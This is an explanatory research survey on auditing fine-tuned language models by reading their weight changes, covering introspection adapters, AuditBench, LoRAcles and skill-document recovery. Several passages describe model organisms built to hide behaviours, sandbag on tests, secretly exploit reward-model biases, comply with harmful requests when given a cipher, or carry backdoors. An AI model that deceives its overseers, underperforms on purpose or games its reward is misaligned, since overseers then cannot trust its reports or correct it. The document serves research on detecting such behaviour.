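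Shenoy and colleagues also asked each model a fixed set of questions without using the agent. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once, but an investigator would still have to work out which answers were correct. The grading was also lenient. One AuditBench model withholds information from users who might harm animals, and under the grading instructions, a report that it brings up animal welfare on every subject counts as correct. Such a report would tell an investigator that the behaviour involves animal welfare, but not that the model withholds anything.

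### Models unlike any in the training set

The adapter's training included no encrypted text and no models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Yet it could often detect the nine models that comply with harmful requests in a cipher and otherwise behave normally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grouped the adapter's answers to 100 questions, discarded what looked like noise, and listed the five most likely behaviours. It did this five times for each model, and 57.8% of the lists included a correct description. Seven of the nine models had at least one list with a correct description.

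The reports mentioned compliance with harmful requests but never the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the ciphers' names appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write. An investigator would therefore learn that fine-tuning made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but not how to trigger that behavior.

One list that counted as a success would still leave much work to do. Its first entry was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a false claim that the adapter often produces. The second entry, that the model follows instructions without questioning whether they are ethical, was correct. The last was that the model is negative and discouraging about everything. Before the researchers condensed the answers into lists, only 7% to 28% of the answers were correct, depending on the model.

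A harder case is the *reward model sycophant*, which secretly exploits 52 biases of its reward model. It admitted to two of these behaviours over 100 questions without the adapter and to 16 with it, including one that it had never directly trained on. This is encouraging because the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model. But no answer stated the aim that connects all 52, which is to get high scores from the reward model. *Diff Mining* found tokens related to about the same share of such a model's behaviours. The adapter's sentences also describe what the model does with each subject, but neither method explains why the behaviours occur together.

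The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained the last two test models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. It made them for a contest in which ten detection methods failed to identify such models reliably. One underperforms in general, and the other only on hacking exercises. With the introspection adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag.

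The difference is hard to interpret. The answers mostly copied the adapter's own training examples, such as "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included," and didn't match what the models do. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter may have responded to some unrelated similarity between these models and the sandbaggers in its training set. They also had no harmless models for comparison, and they chose the adapter with this test in mind. For AuditBench, the ciphers and the sycophant, they used an adapter trained on six families, none of which covered sandbagging or obscured harmful behaviour. For the two sandbaggers, they used one trained on those six plus a sandbagging family, because adding it helped. An investigator who didn't suspect sandbagging would have no reason to switch adapters.

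### Larger models and more varied training

To study the effect of model size, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on the same five families for three Qwen3 models. They left out DPO and tested on new behaviours from those families. The verbalization rate rose from 37.7% on the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% on the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so the increase did not come simply from larger models describing themselves more often.

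The next experiment, on the 14-billion-parameter model, varied the number of families.

| Test models | Trained on one family | Trained on more |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviours from the training families | 20.5% | 64.4% with seven |
| AuditBench | 1.9% | 10.0% with five, then no further gain |

The adapter does far better on fine-tunes similar to those it was trained on than on unfamiliar ones, and adding more families to its training does not close the gap. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, adapters also trained without DPO averaged between about 26% and 41% on AuditBench. This comparison is consistent with Shenoy and colleagues' view that model size matters most among their three changes, although the two base models come from different developers and differ in more than size.

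Training on more models of the same kinds doesn't seem to help much with unfamiliar behaviour. An adapter trained on 40% of the models in each family did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them. This suggests that part of DPO's benefit may come from replacing ordinary training that has stopped being useful.

Adding a family to the training mix can make the adapter less accurate. Shenoy and colleagues trained eight adapters for the Llama model, leaving out a different family each time. The adapter that had seen no benign roleplay described AuditBench behaviours correctly in 40.5% of its answers, while the adapters that had seen it averaged 25.6%. They suspect that training on 100 harmless models makes the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. But the higher figure comes from a single training run, and they say that results vary a good deal between runs. The adapter behind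 the main AuditBench result was trained on six families, including benign roleplay. They found no reliable rule for choosing the mix.

### How little the adapter has to add

On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer performed 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter on all layers. Even a *bias vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at one layer, produced 2.38 times as many correct reports as the model gave without it.

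The bias vector is the same for every fine-tuned model and every token, so it can't contain a translation of thousands of possible diffs into words. The content of a correct report therefore has to come from the fine-tuned model. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that training mostly elicits an ability the model already has instead of teaching a new one. This *elicitation hypothesis* would explain why models can sometimes describe themselves without this training, as Bozoukov and colleagues found, and why an adapter can work on models trained very differently from those it learned on.

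Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. Shenoy and colleagues used the logit lens on the model that adds warnings about hazards and protective gear. Without the adapter, words related to the quirk appeared among the promoted tokens in the middle layers, then faded before the output. With a one-layer adapter, they appeared at more positions and sometimes lasted to the final layer, where they could become part of the answer. Small adapters worked best in the early to middle layers and worse in later ones, probably because too few layers remained to turn the signal into a sentence. The logit-lens analysis covers only one quirk, chosen as a representative case.

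*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) offers a possible explanation for why a model would represent its quirk even when a question has nothing to do with it. The paper examined what several LoRA adapters add to a model's activations, using 20 tokens from an adapter's training data and 20 from an account of the battle of Trafalgar. At nearly all of these tokens, the adapter's contribution lay along the same line, so it was present for the model to describe even when the text was unrelated to the training.

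*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) builds on this by training an adapter to align the activations with the directions of known behaviours. It also reports that the effects from the 2025 work weaken when a behaviour depends on a trigger. But DIT named the topics of models trained to behave normally without their trigger code, so a constant push on the activations is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

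An outside test suggests that the adapter may work partly by changing the character the model plays. *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything 1*, presented at a workshop in August 2026, used the released models and adapter but trained nothing new. It steered the models towards various roles, using directions that other researchers had extracted from unrelated conversations. Steering with a "spy" direction, which the author had expected to suppress confessions, led to about as many correct reports as using the adapter.

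The experiment was small, and its scoring may have overstated how well steering worked. In one example, a model had learned to structure every explanation as a circular journey. When steered, it replied that it likes a conversation to feel like a journey and come full circle. That reply matches the quirk, but the model may just as well have been displaying the quirk as describing it.

In their conference abstract, Shenoy and colleagues call the reports faithful introspection. In the full paper, they do not claim introspection in the strict sense, which would require the model to have access to facts about itself that nobody could work out from its training data.

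### Reports of behaviours that don't exist

The main fault of introspection adapters is their many false reports. When a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training set, its answers tend to describe some of them anyway. This is especially common on the base model M, which has had no fine-tuning to report. Shenoy and colleagues do not give an overall rate, but in their comparison for the sandbagging test, 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models falsely described sandbagging.

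The training procedure probably encourages this. Every model in the training set has a behaviour to report, so "nothing unusual" is never the right answer in the first stage. The second stage doesn't correct this. Under its scoring instructions, a bland answer that would be true of any assistant, such as that it tries to be helpful, gets only 3 or 4 points and can be the rejected answer in a pair but never the preferred one, even though it would be close to the truth for a model with nothing to report.

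Some of the labels are also doubtful, because some models in the rare-quirk family never displayed their quirk in tests, yet the adapter was still trained to report it. Shenoy and colleagues left these models out for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and saw no clear effect on correct reports.

The beginning of an answer can also influence the rest. In the August 2026 test, when the author supplied a misleading opening, reports that had been correct failed. On the base model, even a neutral opening led to a false claim, but this also happened without the adapter, so the adapter is not the only cause.

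Asking about one behaviour at a time may help. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on data that included yes-or-no questions about whether the model has a given behaviour, and it answered more than 90% of these correctly. An investigator could use such questions to check for a particular behaviour, but would need to suspect it already.

False reports are a particular problem for behaviours that M already had. An adapter learns to report differences among fine-tunes of M, so it may not report anything they all inherit from M. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models that never revealed their hidden behaviour under direct questioning and trained a new adapter on fine-tunes of each. When they applied each adapter to its own AuditBench model, 8% and 10% of the answers described the hidden behaviour. When they instead added the same behaviours after the adapter's training,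 the rates were 22% and 26%. An adapter can therefore reveal something about its own base model, but many of its other reports will be false.

### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

In all these tests, someone had implanted the behaviour on purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations worries instead that the model may have accidentally become less safe. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B downloaded from Hugging Face.

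These models come with no description of how their safety changed, so the researchers measured it. They sent each model and its base 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A language model then scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. If the base averages 1.4 in a category and the fine-tune 2.3, the shift is +0.9, so the fine-tune is riskier in that category. The researchers sorted the shifts into five labels, from substantially safer to substantially riskier. These labels form an answer key based on each model's behavior rather than its builder's intentions.

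They also changed the adapter. The standard adapter receives only a layer's input x. Their *Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter* (DAIA) receives the contributions of the base weights and of the diff separately:

Wx + B[A₁N(Wx); A₂N(ΔWx)]

N rescales each contribution to a standard size, A₁ and A₂ compress them, the semicolon joins the results end to end, and B turns them into an addition to the layer's output. This partly answers Goel and colleagues' complaint that a self-describing model can't compare itself with M. The comparison is still incomplete because x comes from the modified earlier layers, so Wx differs from what the unmodified M would have computed.

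The adapters were trained on nine categories and about 80% of the models. Each score below is the average of accuracy and *macro-F1*, a measure that weights every label equally and so penalizes always giving the same answer. Both base models are scored with three labels (safer, unchanged, riskier) and with all five.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
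|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model without an adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Always give the commonest label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| DAIA | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter barely beat always guessing the most common label. DAIA did better, but on Gemma it chose the right direction 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the most common label. The test set contained only about twenty models, roughly a tenth of the total, so small differences are weak evidence.

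The *probe*, a simple classifier that assigns a label based on the model's activations, beat the standard adapter in two of the three tests. The activations thus seem to contain the information about safety, and putting it into words has no clear benefit if the investigator only wants a label.

Yoshida and colleagues therefore also trained the adapters to write freely about what had changed. A language model wrote the target reports, each 200 to 300 words long, after reading the replies of both models. GPT-5.6 Luna graded each answer on how much of the real change it covered and how much of what it described was correct. Both kinds of adapter did much better than the unaided model in every test, with DAIA ahead of the standard adapter. Grades were highest for new models in familiar categories.

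## Can another model read the weight change without running it?

An introspection adapter works only while the fine-tuned model M' is running, so anything the fine-tuning did to M', including training it to keep a secret, can affect the report. *LoRAcles*, presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, avoids running M' by giving the weight diff to a copy of the base model M as part of its input. The copy has an adapter trained to answer questions about the diff. This adapter and the diff can't interfere with each other, as they can in Diff Interpretation Tuning, where both are applied to the model at once. The drawback is that the diff is not applied to the copy's weights, so the copy has to learn what the diff's directions mean.

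### Fine-tunes made from ordinary documents

Training a reader takes thousands of diffs with known descriptions. Goel and colleagues got theirs by choosing topics, and Shenoy and colleagues by designing families of behaviour. *LoRAcles* starts from ordinary documents like those used in *pretraining*, a base model's first and longest round of training. The researchers train a small LoRA adapter on each set of documents, then train the reader to answer questions about the documents from the adapter alone.

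They call this *self-supervised* because the documents supply the right answers. A language model can write and answer questions about a web page without any information about weights, so nobody has to invent or label a behaviour. Some sets contain a single page, such as advice on living with asthma, and others mix 20 or more pages on unrelated subjects. The questions ask for the topic in a few words, a long summary, or a single fact.

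According to its documentation, the released reader *LoRAcle*, built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, was trained on about 13,400 rank-16 adapters, each of which had been trained for only 16 steps. Training used each adapter once, with one question and its answer. LoRAcle's own adapter is much larger than the ones it reads, with a rank of 256 and about 214 million trainable parameters, while the weights of Qwen3-Coder stay fixed. The loss is the same as in DIT.

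### From matrices to direction tokens

A language model takes in tokens, so the weight change first has to become a sequence of tokens. *LoRAcle* splits each changed matrix into its singular directions and turns the strongest ones into *direction tokens*, each a list of numbers the same length as the model's activations.

Fine-tuning can change seven matrices in each layer of the model. Five of them, the query, key and value matrices in the attention block and the gate and up matrices in the block that follows it, take their input from the residual stream, and the procedure keeps their input directions. The other two, the attention output matrix and the down matrix, write to the residual stream, and the procedure keeps their output directions. All of these directions lie in the residual stream, which has 2,048 dimensions in this model, so the reader can receive them in the same form as its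 own activations.

The procedure keeps 16 directions for each kind of matrix in each of the 48 layers:

16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 direction tokens

That is about as long as a prompt of several thousand words. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so its readers take 4,480 tokens.

Qwen3-Coder is a *mixture-of-experts* model. In each layer, the gate, up and down matrices exist in 128 versions, called experts, and the model uses only eight of them for each token. Listing separate directions for every expert would make the input far too long, but averaging the experts' diffs destroys most of the information, and doing so weakened the signal about a hundredfold. If one expert's change is (3, 0) and another's is (−3, 0), their average is zero, although both experts respond to the first coordinate. The procedure therefore computes ΔWᵀΔW for each expert's diff, ΔW, and adds the results. In this example, both products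 have a 9 in the same place, so they add up to 18 instead of cancelling. The strongest directions of the sum are those SVD would find if all the experts' diffs were stacked into one tall matrix.

The product ΔWᵀΔW is identical for ΔW and −ΔW because the two minus signs cancel, and the same is true of the product used for the output directions. A diff and its reverse therefore produce the same direction tokens. This hardly matters when the diff runs from a base model to its fine-tune. But if an investigator subtracts one customer-service model from another, the reader gets the same input in either order, so its description can't show which model has the trait.

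### How the reader receives the tokens

The reader's prompt begins with a sentence explaining that the next block "encodes a weight update applied to you". Then come 5,376 question marks as placeholders, in 16 groups labelled "SVD 0", "SVD 1" and so on, from the strongest directions to the weakest, followed by the investigator's question. After an early layer has processed the prompt, the program adds one direction to the activations at each placeholder:

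h' = h + |h|v

Here h is the activation at the placeholder, |h| is its length, and v is the direction, rescaled to length 1. If h is (6, 8), its length is 10, so adding 10 times the direction (1, 0) gives (16, 8). Multiplying v by |h| makes the added vector as long as the original activation, so it is large enough to affect later layers without overwhelming what was already there.

Rescaling v discards its singular value, so the reader can judge the strength of a direction only from the group it is in. A diff with one dominant direction and 15 negligible ones looks the same to the reader as a diff with 16 directions of nearly equal strength. Doubling the diff doesn't change the tokens, even though the fine-tuned model would probably show the behaviour more strongly.

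The design of LoRAcles partly answers Swadha and colleagues' objection that such a reader has to learn to imitate the network's own computation. The directions come from M's residual stream, and the reader is M, so a direction that represents asthma in the diff should mean something similar in the reader's activations. The reader still has to learn to combine thousands of these directions, which it receives all at once and outside the layers they belong to.

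### The adapter gap

A reader could learn to write plausible summaries of web pages and ignore the diff altogether. To check for this, researchers measure how well it predicts the correct answer with the right diff and with one from a different fine-tune. The *adapter gap* is the difference:

adapter gap = loss with a wrong diff − loss with the right diff

If the reader does not use the diff, the gap is zero. The figures below are for *LoRAcle* on 181 fine-tunes that were not in its training data. The last column converts each loss L to e^(−L), the typical probability the reader assigns to each token of the correct answer.

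| Direction tokens | Loss | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| From the right fine-tune | 1.80 | 16.5% |
| Random numbers | 2.49 | 8.3% |
| From another fine-tune | 2.68 | 6.9% |

The gap is 2.68 − 1.80 = 0.88, or 0.87 when calculated from the unrounded losses. The reader gives each correct token about 2.4 times as much probability with the right diff as with a wrong one.

A wrong diff does more harm than random numbers because it contains information about a different topic. Suppose the correct answer is "asthma". Random numbers don't resemble any fine-tune, so a reader given them might spread its guesses over many common topics and give "asthma" a probability of 1 in 100, for a loss of 4.6. If the reader is given the diff of a model trained on towing equipment, it assigns a high probability to towing, and the probability of "asthma" may drop to 1 in 1,000, for a loss of 6.9.

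The right diff improves on random numbers by 0.69, and a wrong one is worse than random numbers by 0.19, which together make up the gap of 0.88. The 0.69 is the better estimate of how much the right diff helps the reader, since the other 0.19 comes from the wrong diff misleading it. The order of the three losses is good evidence that the reader responds to the content of the diff. If it responded only to whether the tokens looked like a real diff, another fine-tune's tokens would work as well as the right ones.

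A large gap doesn't mean the descriptions are accurate. A reader that always found the right subject but got every name wrong would still predict the correct answers better with the right diff. The measure is most useful for catching readers that have learned nothing from the weights. These readers can be hard to notice because they still write fluent descriptions.

This happened with at least two readers. One was built on OLMo-3.1-32B, whose attention blocks take in the residual stream without rescaling it. With the usual formula, the gap between the reader's loss with a wrong diff and its loss with the right one was about zero. In *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, the developer ceselder fixed this by doubling the added direction, so that h' = h + 2|h|v. On 150 held-out fine-tunes, the loss was then 1.926 with the right diff and 2.470 with a wrong one, a gap of 0.544. Multiplying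 by eight instead of two gave a gap of about 0.50, so the exact strength seems to matter little once the directions are strong enough for the reader to use.

The other failure involved adapters of different ranks. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle*, a reader for Qwen3-14B, was trained on adapters with random ranks from 1 to 32. If α is fixed, LoRA's usual multiplier, α/r, is 32 times as large at rank 1 as at rank 32. The first version of the reader had a gap of about zero throughout training and scored 0% on AuditBench. As ceselder reports in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, the second version used adapters with a multiplier of α/√r, which varies by a factor of only about 5.7 over the same ranks. Its gap rose from 0 to 0.49 over 3,100 training steps.

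ceselder blames the uneven sizes of the directions in the first version. This explanation may be incomplete, because the reader rescales every direction before adding it, which should remove differences in size. The multiplier also affects how fast an adapter learns. Perhaps some of the adapters in the first version had simply not learned their material well enough for a reader to find it.

### Scores on AuditBench

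AuditBench is a much harder test than new sets of documents. The second version of the dynamic-rank reader answered three questions about each model, twice each. At least one of the six answers was right for 27 of the 56 models, which gives an *any-match* score of 48.2%. Only 13.1% of the individual answers were right, so an investigator without the answer key would have to pick out the correct descriptions from far more wrong ones.

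The any-match score is probably somewhat too high because ceselder chose the training checkpoint of the reader where this score peaked. It also depends on the answer key. Grading against loose paraphrases of the hidden behaviours instead of AuditBench's own descriptions multiplied scores by 1.3 to 2.5, which is enough to make comparisons between separately graded methods meaningless.

A separate run varied the number of directions taken from each matrix:

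| Directions per matrix | Models with at least one right answer | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 28.6% | 8.0% |
| 16 | 35.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 35.7% | 10.1% |
| 48 | 42.9% | 11.3% |
| 64 | 32.1% | 9.2% |

The reader did better with more directions, up to 48, even though it had trained on no more than 32. At 64 the score fell, perhaps because the input was too unlike its training data. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable, since with 32 directions the reader scored 35.7% in this run and 48.2% in the main test, a difference of seven models.

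The result for a single direction is surprisingly low. Researchers cut AuditBench adapters down to their strongest directions, ran them, and questioned the resulting models. They found the behaviour at least twice as often. Their test allowed ten guesses instead of six answers, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. The strongest directions apparently contain more information about the behaviour than this reader can extract, which supports Swadha and colleagues' preference for running the adapter.

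### What made later readers better

Other readers for the same base model score much higher. Those with the best scores went through further training after the documents.

| Reader for Qwen3-14B | Models with at least one right answer | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic rank | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| Trained on documents only | 51.8% | not given |
| With added personas | 72.8% | not given |
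| With reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 56.0% |

The personas come from ceselder's *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*. Qwen3-14B played about 10,800 characters, each described in a system prompt, and a separate adapter learned to behave like each character without the prompt. When the adapters learned only from the words Qwen wrote in character, the reader scored 59.4% with 1,000 personas and 52.3% with 11,000. ceselder then trained the adapters to match the probabilities Qwen gave to its 20 likeliest next tokens, which contain more information about a character than the one token Qwen chose. This raised the score to 67.0% with 1,000 personas and 72.8% with 11,000, a larger gain at both sizes than the elevenfold increase in personas produced.

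In April 2026, ceselder's *blessed_run_2* added reinforcement learning. In each of 24 rounds, the reader wrote 16 answers to each of 16 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. On AuditBench, 56.0% of the trained reader's individual answers were correct. Sonnet 4.6 also graded this test, so the reader may have learned in part what that judge accepts. Accuracy again varied with how the hidden behaviour was trained. It was 71.4% for models that learned the behaviour from documents and learned to hide it by imitating rewritten replies, and 42.9% for models that learned the behaviour from conversations and learned to hide it through KTO.

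Further reinforcement learning did not always help. After five more rounds, the share of hidden triggers that the reader could recover had dropped from 60% to 35%, although with 20 test models this is a difference of only five models.

### How many adapters a reader needs

According to *LoRAcles*, performance improves smoothly with the number of training adapters up to 100,000, for both Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, but going further may require refining the method. In a smaller experiment, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, a reader trained on 2,500 adapters found the behaviour of 14.3% of the AuditBench models, and one trained on 25,000 found 30.4%. The share of individual answers that were correct rose from 4.8% to 9.8%, with a dip at 7,500 adapters. The larger collections also came with more training steps (3,125 against 625), so the variety of adapters may not explain all of the improvement.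 The loss on held-out document questions stopped improving after 5,000 adapters, which suggests that the later gains came from handling unfamiliar fine-tunes better.

A reader that sees too few adapters tends to memorize them. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, measured this for the self-description method, using 520 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B from Shenoy and colleagues. After 300 steps, the adapter had seen each model about 18 times and could reproduce the training descriptions almost perfectly, but its accuracy on AuditBench had stopped rising. Their remedy was to create new training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones:

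θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Fine-tunes of the same base usually blend well, so the average shows some of both behaviours, and a language model merges the two descriptions into one. This costs no further fine-tuning. With three-quarters of the training models blended, the share of correct answers on AuditBench rose from about 15% to about 20%.

Boëlle and colleagues suggest using the same technique to train LoRAcles. The technique can't replace new kinds of fine-tune, because averaging two models adds no behaviour that both lacked. The LoRAcle with reinforcement learning scores much higher on the same share-of-answers measure, at 56.0%, but the questions and graders were different, and Boëlle and colleagues used no reinforcement learning.

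### Right subject, wrong names

Readers identify the subject of a fine-tune much more reliably than its specific facts. Given an adapter trained on texts about stone-crushing machinery, ceselder's OLMo reader correctly named cone, jaw and impact crushers, granite and the production of aggregate. However, specific names in its descriptions can be wrong. The documentation of *LoRAcle* also warns that a description can have the right event but the wrong person or organization. It advises using the output as a summary of topics and behaviour, not as a source of exact facts.

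The format of the direction tokens may contribute to these mix-ups. The tokens contain only one half of each pair of singular directions, either the input or the output, so a reader might detect that the change involves two companies and a lawsuit but not which company goes with the lawsuit. The training adapters may also be a cause. After 16 steps on a few documents, an adapter may have learned the subject but not properly learned who did what, in which case no reader could recover the names. Testing readers on adapters shown to recall the names would help separate the two explanations.

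This fault could mislead an investigation. If the reader correctly reports that a model favours one supplier in its recommendations but names the wrong supplier, the finding could still be valuable. But anyone who tested only the named supplier would find nothing and might dismiss the whole description.

*LoRAcles* lists two broader weaknesses: the readers are prone to hallucination, and they identify only the most salient change in behaviour, which limits their use to narrow fine-tunes. Hallucination is unsurprising because the training, like that of introspection adapters, does little to teach the reader to answer that it found nothing. Less salient changes can be missed because the tokens include only the strongest directions. If a company fine-tunes a model on a large set of customer conversations and the model also becomes slightly more willing to help with fraud, the directions for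 the second change may be too weak to be included.

ceselder reports that no reader built with the persona recipe or related recipes has yet detected one consequential change, emergent misalignment, in a test model trained on financial material. The paper reports successes with other subtle changes, including subliminal learning and triggers defined by meaning.

Adapters for ordinary language tasks, such as translation, are also new to a reader trained on documents. *LoL LoRAcle v1*, by ceselder, reports that such a reader had a loss of 4.09 on questions about them. After one pass of training on 4,520 questions about 1,130 of these adapters, its loss on 40 held-out tasks was 1.32. Some of that improvement must come from learning how the answers are worded. Measuring the adapter gap before and after this training would show how much came from reading the weights better.

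### Full-parameter changes and other base models

To read a full-parameter diff, an investigator uses SVD to reduce each matrix to rank 16, then extracts the direction tokens as if the result were a LoRA adapter. This discards any changes that fine-tuning spread over weaker directions. *LoRAcles* reports that readers can describe some behaviours learned in full-parameter fine-tuning, even though they train on LoRA adapters. For a direct comparison, cds-jb released *qwen3-14b-cloud-taboo-fullft*, a fully fine-tuned counterpart of one of the paper's LoRA models, which must keep the word "cloud" secret in a game.

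Each reader works with only one base model. A direction that represents asthma in Qwen3-14B has no particular meaning in Llama, and the two models' activations have different lengths. A new base model therefore needs its own collection of thousands of adapters and its own reader. Boëlle and colleagues consider the same restriction acceptable for self-description adapters because developers rarely release new base models and then fine-tune each one hundreds of times. Their argument also applies to LoRAcles, provided the investigator knows which base model a fine-tuned model came from.

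Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to do without a base model. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to read every weight of another network, with each row of a matrix as one token. The networks it read had a single layer and about 2,000 weights, and it chose short answers from a fixed list to questions such as whether a network had dead neurons. The training networks had ten kinds of harmless defect but no backdoors. The model still distinguished networks with a standard backdoor from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, and scored 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to evade detection. Catching 94% of the standard backdoors meant wrongly flagging 20% of the clean networks.

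Kabra and colleagues' experiments also suggest that learning to simulate a network does little to help a reader find backdoors in it. They first trained the Qwen model to predict a small network's output from its weights. When it had to work through a block of two matrices in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%, which is what a classifier gets by ignoring those matrices. It reached 99% only after they split the calculation into single matrix multiplications and used ordinary code for the rest. Even a network this small was therefore too hard to simulate in one pass, as Swadha and colleagues' objection would predict. When the task was finding backdoors, a reader that started from the simulation training scored 0.73 on the mixture, compared with 0.81 for one that started without it.

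## Can the instructions behind an adapter be recovered in full?

A LoRAcle can often name the subject of a fine-tune, but the details it gives are unreliable, and an investigator may need them. Suppose a company's support model has learned thirty rules for handling refunds. A description that mentions refunds would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether one rule is to refuse every first request. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha and colleagues attempt the harder task of writing out the entire skill document behind an adapter.

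### From a document to an adapter

A skill document, usually a file called SKILL.md, gives an AI agent instructions for a task such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee, and advises users to read any skill from a less trusted source before they use it. Because an agent has to process the document again at every step of a task, some developers convert it into a LoRA adapter. The agent then has the skill without the text in its prompt, but users no longer have a document they can read before using the skill.

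The adapters in the main experiment came from the compiler described in *LatentSkill* (2026), a network that takes in a skill document and directly outputs a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B. In the first stage of the compiler's training, which used about 171,000 skill documents, its adapters had to make Qwen write out a whole document, sometimes after the compiler had received only the beginning. In the second stage, they had to make Qwen reproduce the steps that OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, took in household and search tasks. Because of the first stage, these adapters store some of the document's text as well as its effect on behaviour, which probably makes them easier to read than most adapters.

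### Scoring a recovered document

The main score is *coverage*, the share of the original's key instructions that appear in the recovered document. All methods use the same list of key instructions, fixed before scoring starts. A judge model estimates the probability that the recovered document contains each instruction. Leaving partial matches aside, coverage is the average of these estimates. For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for four instructions give a coverage of 45%.

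A document could get high coverage by listing every instruction anyone might think of. Swadha and colleagues therefore also measure *unsupported content*. They split the recovered document into small units by a fixed rule and have the judge check a sample of them against the original. The score is the share of units that the original doesn't support.

Two of the recovered documents illustrate what the scores mean. One skill explains how to use Zustand, a library for web applications. The recovered version, with a coverage of 68%, keeps the structure and most of the code but gets the name of one function wrong and leaves another out. The other skill sends requests for animations to four more specialized skills. Its recovered version, with a coverage of 27%, rewords the steps, invents a second tier of them, and is almost twice as long as the original.

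In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same two measures for the related problem of recovering the instructions in a model's prompt from its activations. When they train their reader, they penalize a missed instruction more than an invented one, because an auditor can see an invented instruction but has no sign that one was missed. With a weight diff, seeing an invented instruction may not help much, since the auditor doesn't have the original instructions to check it against.

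Unlike Gressel and colleagues, Swadha and colleagues had no human labels for calibrating their judge, and a second judge gave every method higher coverage. Their ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than their exact percentages. An adapter may also have failed to learn some of the instructions in its document, in which case even a perfect method for reading the adapter would not reach 100% coverage.

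### Three ways to read the same adapter

The *soft-prompt reader* uses an encoder to turn the adapter's weights into a soft prompt, without ever running the adapter. A language model trained for this task then writes the document from that prompt.

The *keyword reader* doesn't run the adapter either. It applies the logit lens to the adapter's output directions to get a list of words, then adds instruction lines retrieved from a collection of skill documents. The writing model therefore receives ordinary text, which it can already process.

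The *Executing Writer* attaches the adapter to Qwen and trains a second, rank-16 adapter on top of it to write the document. This design is close to that of Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which also runs the diff and the trained adapter together. As a check, Swadha and colleagues replaced the writer with the public DIT adapter, which identified the hidden topic of a weight diff in 11 of 12 cases.

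On 37 skills that were not in the training data, the two versions of the Executing Writer recovered 38.7% and 43.7% of the key instructions, while no reader that used only the weights recovered more than 22.7%. Copying the most similar document from the training collection recovered 26.9%, more than any weights-only reader, partly because seven of the 37 skills had a near-copy in the collection. On the other 30, copying recovered 15.3%, and the Executing Writer still recovered 37% to 40%.

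With another skill's adapter attached, the Executing Writer recovered only 1.3% to 1.5% of the instructions, so its score depends almost entirely on the adapter rather than on general knowledge of how skill documents look. With the correct adapter, its documents still contained fewer than half of the real instructions. 39% of their units had no support in the original, compared with 54% to 66% for the other methods.

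The weights do identify the skill. An encoder that compares adapters with documents picked the right document for all 37 test adapters when that document was among the candidates. A keyword score that needs no training was also good at distinguishing an adapter's own document from the most similar other one, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.905 on 537 adapters. Users could run such a check to see whether an adapter matches its advertised skill. However, the check applies to the skill as a whole, so an adapter with all the advertised instructions plus a harmful one would probably pass.

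### How much information gets through

The adapter gap shows how much information each reader gets from the adapter. Swadha and colleagues measured it on 100 skills, using each reader's loss on the original document.

| Reader | Loss, right adapter | Loss, wrong adapter | Gap | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 1.220 | 1.221 | 0.001 | about 1 |
| Keywords | 1.292 | 1.375 | 0.083 | about 120 |
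| Keywords and retrieved lines | 1.271 | 1.398 | 0.127 | about 180 |
| Executing Writer, better version | 0.289 | 3.934 | 3.645 | about 5,260 |

The losses are in *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts them to bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The Executing Writer's loss of 3.645 nats per token is about 5.26 bits per token, or 5,260 bits for a 1,000-token document.

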